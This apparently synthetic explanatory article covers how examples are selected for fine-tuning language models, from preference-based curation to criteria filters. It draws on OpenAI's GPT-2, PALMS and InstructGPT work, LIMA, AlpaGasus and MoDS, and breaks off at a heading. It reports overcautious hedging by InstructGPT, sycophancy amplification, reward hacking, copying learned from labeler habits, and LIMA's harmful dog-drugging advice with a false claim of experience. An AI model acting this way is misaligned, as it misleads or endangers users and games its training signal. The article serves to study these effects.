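# Choosing fine-tuning examples for language models: human preference compared with explicit criteria

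## How the choice of examples changes a fine-tuned model

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives, whether or not the continuation answers a question. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides current post-training into supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference fine-tuning on people's comparisons, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Each method requires deciding which responses are good. In supervised fine-tuning, developers make this decision when they choose the examples the model will imitate, based either on what people like or on a standard stated in advance.

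Supervised fine-tuning further trains a language model to reproduce chosen example responses, each paired with a prompt. Training adjusts the model to make each token (a word or a piece of one) of the response more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of data selection, gives the loss for one example as the sum of −log P(token | earlier tokens) over the response. This sum has no term for the quality of the example, so a flattering answer is treated the same way as an accurate one. The developer's judgement of quality therefore affects training only through what the training set contains.

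The examples come from a pool, the full set of candidates, which people may have written or a model may have generated. A selector is any procedure, human or automatic, for deciding which examples to keep. Qin and colleagues describe a selector as a scoring function plus a rule for using the scores. A threshold rule keeps every example that scores above a fixed mark, so the amount of data varies with the quality of the pool. A percentile rule keeps a fixed share, such as the best tenth, even if the whole pool is bad.

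Preference methods start with preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label that marks the better one. A preference model, also called a reward model, learns from many such pairs to predict which response people would prefer. In its usual form, the Bradley–Terry model, each response y has a numerical reward r(y), and the probability that people prefer y to y′ is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))). Reinforcement learning scores the outputs of the model being trained and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from a preference model, a program, or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade examples against written instructions. Sometimes the model being trained gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Researchers may use a honeypot evaluation to test whether a trained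 model misbehaves in a scenario that gives it the opportunity.

### Who judges, and by what question

The contrast between human preference and explicit criteria combines two separate choices. Developers choose whether a person or a machine does the judging and whether to ask the judge "which do you prefer?" or "does this meet the rule?", and they use all four combinations.

Either a person or a model can choose the preferred examples. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes how the dataset JourneyDB contains these enlarged pictures. For Llama 2, its 2023 language model, Meta sampled several responses to a prompt, ranked them with a preference model and fine-tuned on the highest-ranked ones.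 *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) mentions this procedure.

Either a verifier or a person can apply a rule for choosing examples. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer, which its developers fine-tuned only on recorded attempts that had passed a verifier. People can also mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and Qin and Springenberg (2025) describe this as a natural source of filtered data in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*.

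A human-preferred example is one that a developer keeps because people rated it highly or chose it over another, whether or not it satisfies a written rule. Criteria-based filtering keeps examples that meet a standard stated in advance, such as a checklist, a test or a score threshold. An experiment that compares examples chosen by users' votes with examples chosen by a program's tests changes both the judge and the basis for judgment, so either change could explain a difference between the resulting models. Preference models add to the confusion because they produce a numerical score that looks like an explicit criterion, although nobody has written down what the score represents.

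The two questions also differ in form. A comparison always has a winner, even when both responses are bad. A rule can reject everything.

### Selection as reweighting

Let p(y|x) be the share of response y among the pool's responses to prompt x. A selector gives each example a weight w(x,y), which is the chance that the example enters training, or the number of times it does so. The training set then follows the distribution

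q(y|x) = p(y|x) · w(x,y) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average weight over the pool's responses to x and makes the probabilities add up to one. Supervised fine-tuning fits the model to q(y|x). Given enough data and a model flexible enough to represent q, the best fit is q itself, as Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) set out in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*. A real model only comes near it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, has the same result in other terms: training only on positively rewarded samples is a fit to the pool multiplied by the reward.

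If a response is absent from the pool, p is zero and no weight can bring it in. The model may still generalise beyond its examples, but a developer who wants that response in the training data has to write it or rewrite an existing one. Moreover, the weight falls on the response as a whole. A rule about honesty that keeps an answer also keeps its length, its tone and its layout. For any attribute g of a response, such as "is long" or "agrees with the user", the average changes by

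Cov(g, w) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the pool. An attribute becomes more common exactly when it goes together with a high weight, whether or not anyone intended the weight to reward it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for reinforcement learning that penalises distance from the starting model, and for choosing the highest-scoring of N samples. When the attribute is either present or absent, the shift is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is its share in the pool. A behaviour that the starting model almost never shows therefore barely moves at first, whatever the bias in the scores.

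Filtering a whole pool of examples also changes the mix of prompts. If the filter rejects most answers to medical questions, those questions become rarer in training. Picking the best answer to each prompt leaves the mix unchanged.

The usual measure of how far selection has moved the training distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of log(q/p), where p is the distribution of the pool and q is the distribution after selection. A pass/filter gives each response a weight of 1 or 0, so q is the pool conditioned on acceptance. If the filter accepts a fraction A of the pool, each accepted response becomes 1/A times as probable, and the divergence is −log A. In natural logarithms, this is 0.69 for a filter that keeps half the pool and 2.30 for one that keeps a tenth. A spelling rule and an honesty rule that each keep half the pool therefore produce the same divergence,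 even though they favor different responses. A percentile rule fixes the divergence in advance, whereas under a score threshold it depends on how much of the pool passes.

Keeping the best of n responses to each prompt gives a divergence from the original model of at most log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.19 for n = 2 and 1.40 for n = 10. Papers had long treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The divergence in this case never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every individual response is improbable and n is not too large, which is common with long texts.

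### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose users state a false claim in their prompts and 20% of the responses in the pool endorse it. Those responses show sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

Raters see two responses drawn at random and keep the one they prefer. Both responses endorse the claim in 4% of pairs, neither does in 64%, and only one does in the remaining 32%. Raters choose the endorsing response in 60% of these mixed pairs and have no preference when both or neither endorse the claim. The training set therefore contains 4% + 0.6 × 32% = 23.2% endorsements. This is equivalent to weighting each endorsing response by 1.16 and every other response by 0.96.

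A rise of three points can grow into a large change over repeated rounds of training. Suppose the developer trains the model on these choices until it matches them, samples new responses from it and asks the raters again. The share becomes 26.8%, then 30.7%, and passes one half in the eighth round, even though the raters' taste has not changed.

Suppose the raters are replaced with a filter meant to reject responses that endorse a false claim. It catches 90% of these and wrongly rejects 5% of the other responses. If 20 of every 100 responses endorse a false claim, the filter keeps 2 of them and 76 of the others, so endorsements make up 2 of the 78 responses kept, or 2.6%.

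Part of this advantage comes from the form of the question rather than from better judgement. Even raters who never chose an endorsement over a correction would have to keep one response from each pair in which both endorse the claim. Endorsements would then make up 4% of the training set, more than the error-prone filter leaves. If the raters chose from three responses instead of two, the share would fall to 0.8%.

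However, the filter can also raise the share of long answers, even though none of its rules mentions length. Suppose that 30% of the pool's responses are long, and that the filter passes 92% of the long ones and 72% of the short ones, perhaps because longer answers more often include a correction. The overall acceptance rate is still 78%, but long answers now make up 35.4% of the accepted responses (27.6 in 78). A developer who measured only endorsements would see a clear success and miss this change in style. Zeng and colleagues found a similar effect in practice. In the data that a quality-based selector kept, the share of long answers was 1.68 times their share of the pool.

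Total divergence is a poor guide to which procedure did more harm. The filter moves the distribution by −log 0.78, or about 0.25, if it always gives the same verdict on the same response. The raters' choice moves it by only 0.003, but in the wrong direction.

Applying a filter with fixed verdicts a second time changes nothing, because every remaining example has already passed. If the filter is an LLM judge whose verdicts vary from run to run, repeated passes would keep shifting both endorsement and length. Repeated selection by comparison also keeps changing the set of examples, as long as the responses still differ in something that raters care about.

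### Repeated retraining on what people choose

Ferbach and colleagues worked out the long-run result of this kind of loop. In their model, a generator produces K samples and a person picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the reward the person assigns to the sample. The next generator trains on the chosen samples. With K = 2, this is the pairwise step of the worked example.

They prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least (K−1)/K times the variance of e^r, divided by the highest possible value of e^r. The average therefore keeps rising as long as the samples differ in reward. In the limit, it reaches the maximum and the variance falls to zero. If the original generator gave some probability to samples with the highest reward, only those samples remain, in their original proportions, so the 60% preference of the invented raters above leads to 100% endorsement.

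When K is very large, each round multiplies the distribution by e^r. After t rounds, the result is the same as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the starting model. This process doesn't involve training a preference model or training on the rejected samples.

The proof assumes that all curators in all rounds share one fixed reward function and that the reward has an upper limit. It also assumes that the generator can represent any distribution and fits its training data exactly, which no real training run achieves. The experiments used artificial two-dimensional data and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so they give no direct evidence about language models. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, a classifier replaced the human curator, and the reward was its probability that a picture showed an airplane. The researchers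 generated 50,000 pictures in each round and kept 2,500, and over ten rounds the output collapsed into airplanes. The other CIFAR-10 experiment is closer to the problem of length in the worked example, because the reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it assigned. This reward did not single out any class, but it differed between classes, and the proportions of the ten classes drifted apart.

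Mixing original data into every round counteracts the collapse. Ferbach and colleagues show that the reward still ends up above its starting level, and the divergence from the original distribution stays bounded as long as curated samples make up less than 1/K of each round's data. If a third of each round in the worked example came from the raters' choices and the rest from the original pool, endorsements would level off at 21.7%.

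Two later papers test how far this reassuring result holds. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) replaces the single shared taste with raters who disagree and choose noisily. Without original data the loop still converges, but a small change in the reward can send it to a different end point. For example, if the invented raters chose the endorsing response in 51% of mixed pairs, endorsement would eventually take over, and at 49% it would die out. Mixing in enough original data makes the end point stable. Malicious curation is harder to correct. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports experiments on CIFAR-10 in which a limited amount of real data failed to undo it.

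### Filtered imitation as reinforcement learning

Ferbach and colleagues find a connection between selecting examples and reinforcement learning when selection is repeated over many rounds. Qin and Springenberg find the connection in a single round, building on older results about reward-weighted imitation.

Reinforcement learning tries to maximise J, the average reward R of the model's own outputs. The available examples, however, come from the pool. So the first step rewrites J as an average over the pool in which each example has the weight u, its probability under the model divided by its probability in the pool. The second step uses the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, which holds for every positive number. Put into J, it gives

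J ≥ average over the pool of [R · log(probability of the example under the model)] + a constant.

If the reward R is 1 for an accepted example and 0 for a rejected one, the rejected examples contribute nothing, which leaves the log-probability of the accepted examples, up to a scale factor. Supervised fine-tuning maximises this same quantity, so fine-tuning on filtered data raises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective for this reward.

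The argument requires a pass/fail reward that arrives at the end of the output. The pool must be drawn from a reference policy (a person or a model) that could have produced anything the trained model can produce, and training must start from that policy or an approximation of it. At the start of training, u equals 1 and the two sides of the inequality are equal. As the model moves away from the pool, the bound loosens, and improving it becomes a less reliable sign of improvement in the true objective.

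Fine-tuning only on successful examples can preserve a worse strategy, as a toy problem shows. An agent pulls one of two levers; the right one always gives a reward and the left one does so half the time. If the pool contains both pulls equally often, selecting the successes removes the failed left pulls but keeps the lucky ones, so two thirds of the selected examples are right pulls and one third are left pulls. A model that imitates these examples exactly will still pull left a third of the time, whereas full reinforcement learning would abandon the left lever.

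Qin and Springenberg propose tightening the bound by giving accepted examples more weight as the model assigns them higher probability. They report 66.7% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and better results than plain fine-tuning on the same data. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that the weighted version averaged 31.86 on five mathematics benchmarks, against 30.28 for plain fine-tuning, but did worse than plain fine-tuning in some combinations of model and test. The lower bound does not depend on which method performs better, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives it again and builds on it.

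The derivation holds whether a person or a program decides what counts as success, so a flaw in the filter has the same effect as a flaw in a reward. In practice, though, a single round of filtering can select a response that exploits the flaw only if the pool already contains one, whereas a model under reinforcement learning keeps producing new outputs and may find the exploit itself. Sampling again from the retrained model and filtering the results narrows this difference.

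When a trained model turns out too agreeable, what a developer can conclude depends partly on who or what judged the examples and on the question the judge had to answer. Shapira and colleagues point out that where the reward is supposed to track correctness, as with a unit test or a proof checker, a tilt towards agreement means someone specified the check badly. But a preference model with the same tilt may accurately reflect what the raters chose.

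## OpenAI's early experiments: labelers' favourites and examples written to a standard

In 2019 OpenAI trained a preference model that learned the choices of its labelers (paid workers who judge outputs), but those choices were not what the researchers wanted. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. A labeler read a passage and four possible responses and picked the best. The researchers trained the preference model on these picks and used it to supply the reward for reinforcement learning, so GPT-2 did not imitate the labelers' favourites directly.

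### Summaries that labelers preferred

The method worked well on simple tasks. Labelers preferred the tuned model to the original 88% of the time when the task was to continue a passage of fiction in a "positive and happy" way, and this took only 5,000 comparisons. The researchers also trained a version on an automatic score from a classifier that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Labelers preferred the version trained on human choices in 77% of passages. This early result supports human preference over an automatic score, but the classifier had been trained only on product reviews, and the judges came from the same workforce whose choices had trained the preferred version.

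Summarization was harder. The main models were trained on 60,000 comparisons and summarized either Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. OpenAI told labelers to look for a useful summary that accurately stated the important points and made sense on its own, and to treat a summary as bad if it included information missing from the text. The instructions included nothing about copying. The tuned models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news.

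OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) offers two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, so a reward for accuracy also rewards copying. But this doesn't explain why labelers preferred the copied summaries to ones that people had written, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts and 84% to 16% on news. The researchers thought the human-written summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. Their second explanation was a suspicion that labelers were saving time by checking whether a summary copied the text and choosing it if so. Labelers also preferred a baseline consisting of the text's first three sentences to the human-written summaries, which fits this suspicion but doesn't prove it.

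Copying helped keep the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 news summaries and 30 Reddit summaries from each model for unsupported statements. The copying model was accurate in 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit summaries. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries, which the researchers considered better examples, was accurate in only 19 and 8. It paraphrased, and in doing so swapped names or merged sentences that did not belong together. The sample is small and the researchers were judging their own models, but the gap is large.

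Written instructions could also influence the model through the labelers' choices. In the fiction task, the researchers told labelers never to choose a sexually explicit continuation, even a cheerful one. When a programming error then reversed the sign of the reward, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, so the preference model had evidently learned the rule. The labelers had no rule about copying, so on that point the model learned from their habits.

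For a follow-up on Reddit summaries in 2020, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour instead of by the summary, and explained in detail what it meant by quality. Labelers now preferred the model's summaries to those written by the original posters. They also tended to prefer longer summaries, and the model drifted to the longest length allowed. Adjusting for length reduced the preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter model from 70% to 65%, so length accounted for less than half of the gain. Closer supervision had improved the labels, but incidental preferences such as this one still affected them, a problem that later studies of raters have measured in more detail.

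### Eighty answers written to stated positions

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, began with a description of the behaviour they wanted. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-3, with no preference model or reward. A writer composed each answer to fit a position in that description, rather than selecting it from a pool, so the training data could contain answers that GPT-3 would rarely have produced.

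The researchers chose eight sensitive categories and wrote a position for each. The position on human characteristics, for example, was that the model should treat beauty and likeability as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards. They then wrote 80 questions, of which 70 covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy. The other ten targeted categories where the model had done badly, with questions such as "What makes a person beautiful?" For these ten, the researchers drafted outlines that applied the positions, and a professional writer turned them into answers. The writer answered the 70 broad questions without outlines, but the researchers checked the answers and changed them where necessary. A style guide asked for encyclopedic prose, with no first person, anecdotes or irrelevant points. The finished answers ran from 40 to 340 words. After testing the model on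 a validation set, the researchers improved the dataset once.

The quality of the writing seems to have mattered as well as the positions the answers took. In a first attempt, one of the researchers wrote the answers herself, and the resulting model wrote worse and tended to give more biased answers. The researchers did not investigate why.

To check whether any good prose would have the same effect, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned control models on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia, matched in length to the values-targeted answers. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) describes this control set as similar to the values-targeted set in size and writing style. However, the values-targeted examples and the test both used a question-and-answer format and the snippets did not, so some of the advantage over the control models could come from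 practice at answering questions. Solaiman and Dennison suggest a sharper control for future work, a dataset written to the opposite values.

The test had 40 questions, five for each category. Each model answered every question three times, for a total of 120 answers per model size. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched the written position, without knowing which model it came from. Only six of the 40 questions resembled one in the training set.

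The researchers tested eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The values-targeted models got higher ratings than the base and control models, and their ratings rose with size. Automatic toxicity scores also improved most in the largest models. On most tests of general ability, the values-targeted models scored within one percentage point of the base model. The average human ratings for the largest size were as follows:

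| Category | Base model | Values-targeted model |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse, violence and threat | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Political opinion and destabilization | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

The gains range from 1.8 points on human characteristics to 0.2 on terrorism. An answer with a serious fault could still receive a rating near 4. When a child asked about sexual abuse by a teacher, the largest values-targeted model identified grooming and listed people the child could tell, but it also wrote that the child should be "very grateful" to have a choice. Solaiman and Dennison picked this answer because its rating was close to the category's average.

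The two researchers chose the values, relying largely on US and international human rights law and on Western movements for equality. They called this the lens they felt able to model and did not present the positions as universal. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a paper on value conflicts in GPT-3, says that the method takes a lot of labour, time and money, and that the values of the engineers, writers and evaluators all need consideration. The evaluators had less freedom than the GPT-2 labelers because they scored how well answers agreed with someone else's position. Their ratings show that 80 examples can move a large model towards a written standard. The test did not measure whether users would have liked the answers better.

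### Keeping only samples rated 7 out of 7

In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its training in three steps. Contractors wrote example responses, called demonstrations, for supervised fine-tuning. Labelers then ranked model outputs to train a preference model, and reinforcement learning followed. Many readers assumed that text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model that OpenAI sold access to in 2022, was trained the same way.

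In October 2022, OpenAI published an index of models for researchers that listed the training method for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 as "FeedME", meaning supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. Reinforcement learning against a preference model came with the next version, text-davinci-003, as Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* also explains. OpenAI had said in its earlier announcement that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different training method", but did not explain the difference. Participants in an online discussion headed *openai lied about sft vs rlhf* argue over whether this was deception. One thought that OpenAI had not explicitly lied but had done little as an organisation to correct an easy misreading. Another challenged the others to name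 anyone who had read the documents correctly before October.

FeedME is the simplest form of selection by human preference, because samples that a labeler rates 7 are used for training without a preference model in between. A 7 records the labeler's overall judgement, and a response does not have to pass any particular check to receive it, so the fixed cut-off only resembles a criterion.

Such ratings have known weaknesses. Ziegler and colleagues tried scores from 1 to 10 before settling on comparisons, and found that two good labelers often used the scale differently and that scores drifted as labelers got used to a changing model. Top marks may also be common. In the 2020 summarization project, labelers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the model's summaries. A filter that accepted 45% of a pool would produce a divergence of only 0.80, little more than a filter that kept half would.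 OpenAI's description of FeedME does not include the share of samples that scored 7, or the ratio of those samples to demonstrations.

### What the labelers had to look for

The closest published guide to what a score of 7 meant is the one for InstructGPT, which mixes preference with criteria. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, selected partly for agreeing with the researchers' judgements. For each output, a labeler gave an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions, such as whether the output failed to follow the instruction, contained violent content, denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice. The labeler then ranked all the outputs for the prompt.

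When labeling training data, the contractors had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI reversed this priority for most tasks. The published excerpt of the instructions comes from the evaluation version, so it doesn't reflect the priorities used in training. It defines the three qualities with examples, and in borderline cases labelers were to choose the output they would "rather receive from a customer assistant". DeepMind used more explicit criteria for its chatbot Sparrow, also from 2022, giving raters separate written rules to apply.

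OpenAI told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a readiness to admit uncertainty. This sensible instruction may have made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the largest InstructGPT model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately, and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labelers favoured hedged answers because of the instruction and that the preference model learned this preference. The problem therefore probably came from a criterion the researchers wrote, unlike the GPT-2 labelers' habit, which nobody had asked for.

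### Narrowed outputs and whose opinions they reflected

The confusion over text-davinci-002 affected an argument about why tuned models give such uniform answers. One online essay had blamed the model's habit of returning to a few outputs on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its author then learned that OpenAI had not used reinforcement learning on text-davinci-002 itself, so the observations still held but needed another explanation.

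Reinforcement learning may still have contributed indirectly. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team, said that the highly rated samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had undergone reinforcement learning, text-davinci-002 could have copied their narrowness. Selecting highly rated samples could also have narrowed the outputs by itself, as in the loops that Ferbach and colleagues analysed. Telling these explanations apart would require the training data, which OpenAI has kept private.

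Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, measured something related, the spread of a model's answers to opinion polls. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, to nine models and recorded the probability each model gave to every answer. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The score for one question is

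1 − W / (N − 1),

where N is the number of answers and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by how many steps along the scale it moves. Suppose a question has four ordered answers and everyone in a group picks the first. A model that always picks the second answer scores 0.67, and one that always picks the fourth scores 0. The researchers averaged this score over all the questions.

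| Model | Training | Very conservative | Very liberal | Income under $30,000 | Income $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | Base model | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| text-davinci-001 | Demonstrations and samples rated 7 | 0.697 | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| text-davinci-002 | Demonstrations and samples rated 7 | 0.734 | 0.761 | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning | 0.661 | 0.711 | 0.692 | 0.708 |

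The base model matched very conservative and very liberal respondents about equally well. The score for very liberal respondents was 0.027 higher with text-davinci-002 and 0.050 higher with text-davinci-003. A caption in the paper attributes the shift towards liberal and high-income groups to "RLHF trained" models, but part of it was already present in text-davinci-002, which learned by imitation. A tuned model from AI21 Labs behaved much like the base models, so not every kind of tuning produces the shift.

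The narrowing was most extreme in text-davinci-003. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, even on subjects that divide people within a single political group. Santurkar and colleagues describe the result as close to a caricature, with approval of Joe Biden above 99%. This is evidence that reinforcement learning narrowed the outputs further than FeedME had, but it is limited because OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two versions. Comparing either version with davinci gives even weaker evidence, because both came from the newer GPT-3.5 family and davinci came from GPT-3.

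Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the models reproduce the labelers' views, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or workers behind its commercial models. What is known about the labelers only partly fits the models' opinions. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey, about nine in ten had a university degree and none was 65 or older. The tuned OpenAI models tended to match educated respondents, and every model matched people over 65 poorly. But only 17% of the contractors who answered were American, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each, while the polls covered only people in the United States. Multiple-choice answers may also differ from what a model writes in conversation.

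None of these experiments held the pool of candidate responses fixed and changed only the rule for selecting from it. The GPT-2 project compared reinforcement learning on labelers' choices with imitation of summaries from another source. Solaiman and Dennison compared newly written answers with unrelated prose, and the successive davinci models differed in their training method and possibly in their data. In the 2020 summarization project, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not tested whether spending the same budget on high-quality demonstrations would have achieved more, because of the cost. On the InstructGPT labeling form, however, labelers gave each output both an overall score and a set of yes/no judgements. Researchers with those records could fine-tune one copy of a model on responses that scored 7 and another on an equal number that passed every yes/no check, using the same prompts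 for both.

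## Small training sets: picked by hand, graded by a model, or chosen for length

In 2023 and 2024, several research groups used supervised fine-tuning to train the same openly available base models, mostly Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2, on small sets of examples chosen by different rules. Some groups kept the pool of examples fixed and changed only the selection rule, which OpenAI's early experiments had not done. This research began with the claim that a thousand good examples are enough.

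### LIMA: forum votes and the researchers' own standards

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples. They hypothesized that a model learns almost everything it knows before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it what format to use with users. If so, a few examples in a consistent style should be enough.

The researchers used community votes to help choose 550 of the examples. For 400 of these, they took high-scoring questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the top answer to each if its score was at least 10. They picked the other 150 by hand from the most upvoted posts in a Reddit forum for creative writing. The remaining 450 examples did not depend on votes and consisted of 200 how-to articles from the moderated site wikiHow, 50 items from an existing collection of language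 tasks and 200 answers the researchers wrote themselves.

The researchers used votes only to find candidate examples, then chose among them by their own standards. On Stack Exchange, they threw out any answer that was shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, was written in the first person, or referred to other answers. They also spread the sample across sites to get varied questions. They trusted Reddit's votes less, because witty or sarcastic comments often got more votes than informative ones. They took only questions from Reddit's general question forum, for use in testing, because the top answers weren't reliable. The answers they wrote themselves had a uniform tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it.

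To test these filters, researchers fine-tuned one copy of a smaller LLaMA on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded the outputs for helpfulness from 1 to 6, and the model trained on filtered examples scored half a point higher. The unfiltered set lacked both the vote threshold and the style rules, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The grading instructions also favoured the style that the filters had selected. An answer needed detail to get a 4 and headings, bullet points or numbered lists to get a 6. The filters had removed short answers, and the clean-up of web formatting had deliberately kept lists.

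In the main evaluation, crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts, and GPT-4 repeated the task with the same instructions. The crowd workers rated LIMA's answer as better or equally good in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard and 43% with GPT-4. These figures are little evidence about how to select examples, because they include ties and the rival models had different base models. LIMA also beat a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 machine-written examples, which is a fairer comparison, although the two training sets came from different pools.

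A small training set leaves gaps. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples showed a refusal of all or part of a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but it did worse when the harmful intent was implicit. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog to keep it quiet, LIMA's reply included a claim to have used an antihistamine on dogs before and an explanation of how to give it.

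### AlpaGasus: a score for accuracy

The 52,000 machine-written examples were the Alpaca dataset, which Stanford researchers had generated with text-davinci-003. Many of its answers are wrong or empty. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced LIMA's hand-picking with an LLM judge. They showed ChatGPT each instruction and response and asked it to rate the response's accuracy from 0 to 5, without defining accuracy further. After looking at the distribution of scores, they set the threshold at 4.5, which kept 9,229 of the 52,002 examples.

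The training script and base model were the same for the filtered and full sets. GPT-4 scored pairs of answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. Each pair was presented in both orders to cancel any preference for position. By these scores, the model trained on the filtered set did better than the one trained on the full set on all four collections of test prompts. It also beat a model trained on 9,000 random examples, so the smaller size of the training set cannot explain the gain. With a threshold of 4.0, which kept 39,000 examples, most of the advantage over the full set disappeared.

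Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the filtered model won 63 times, lost 33 times and tied 64 times against the model trained on the full set. This is useful support from outside the GPT family, but the comparison did not include the model trained on the random set.

Tests with fixed answers showed much smaller differences. Filtering raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 33.01 to 33.76, but lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 40.86 to 38.78. The filter also removed 88% of the examples that mentioned common programming languages, compared with 82% of all examples, and Chen and colleagues blame this for the model's weaker coding. The rating prompt didn't mention code, so this imbalance was unintended.

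The ratings Chen and colleagues published also raise doubts about whether the score measured accuracy. They applied the same filter to Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by people. ChatGPT rated a correct one-sentence definition of a bicameral legislature only 4.0, explaining that it was accurate but could have included more information or examples. The filter's threshold was 4.5, so it rejected the answer for being brief. Yet "Good luck" received a 5 as a translation of "Bonne chance", so the score was not simply a measure of length either.

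### MoDS: preference, coverage and need

Du, Zong and Zhang (2023), in *MoDS*, brought human preference back into the selection through a preference model. Their method has three steps:

1. A public preference model, trained on several sets of human feedback, scores every example in the pool. Those above a threshold go through.
2. An algorithm picks a varied "seed" set from these. At each step, it adds the instruction farthest from all those already chosen, with distance measured between numerical representations of the texts.
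3. The researchers fine-tune the base model on the seed set and have it answer all the instructions that passed the first step. The preference model scores these answers, and instructions with low-scoring answers count as ones the model still needs. The algorithm picks a varied subset of these to add to the seed set.

The researchers then fine-tuned the original 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on the combined set. They chose 1,000 examples from Alpaca in this way, and 4,000 from a mixed pool of 214,526. In both cases, the model trained on the selection did better than one trained on the full pool. ChatGPT and GPT-4 judged the answers for relevance and accuracy, with no human raters.

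The threshold in the first step was 0 for Alpaca and 1 for the mixed pool. In a Bradley–Terry model, though, only the difference between two scores for the same prompt is meaningful. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt would leave all predicted choices between its answers unchanged, but could push all the scores over the threshold. The threshold may still work in practice, and it did reject an answer that wrongly gave 2³ + 3² as 11.

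Du and colleagues showed that choosing for coverage beat random choice among examples that had passed the preference filter, and that adding the "needed" examples beat using a larger seed set. They kept the filter in both experiments, so it is unclear how much the preference scores contributed.

### The thousand longest answers

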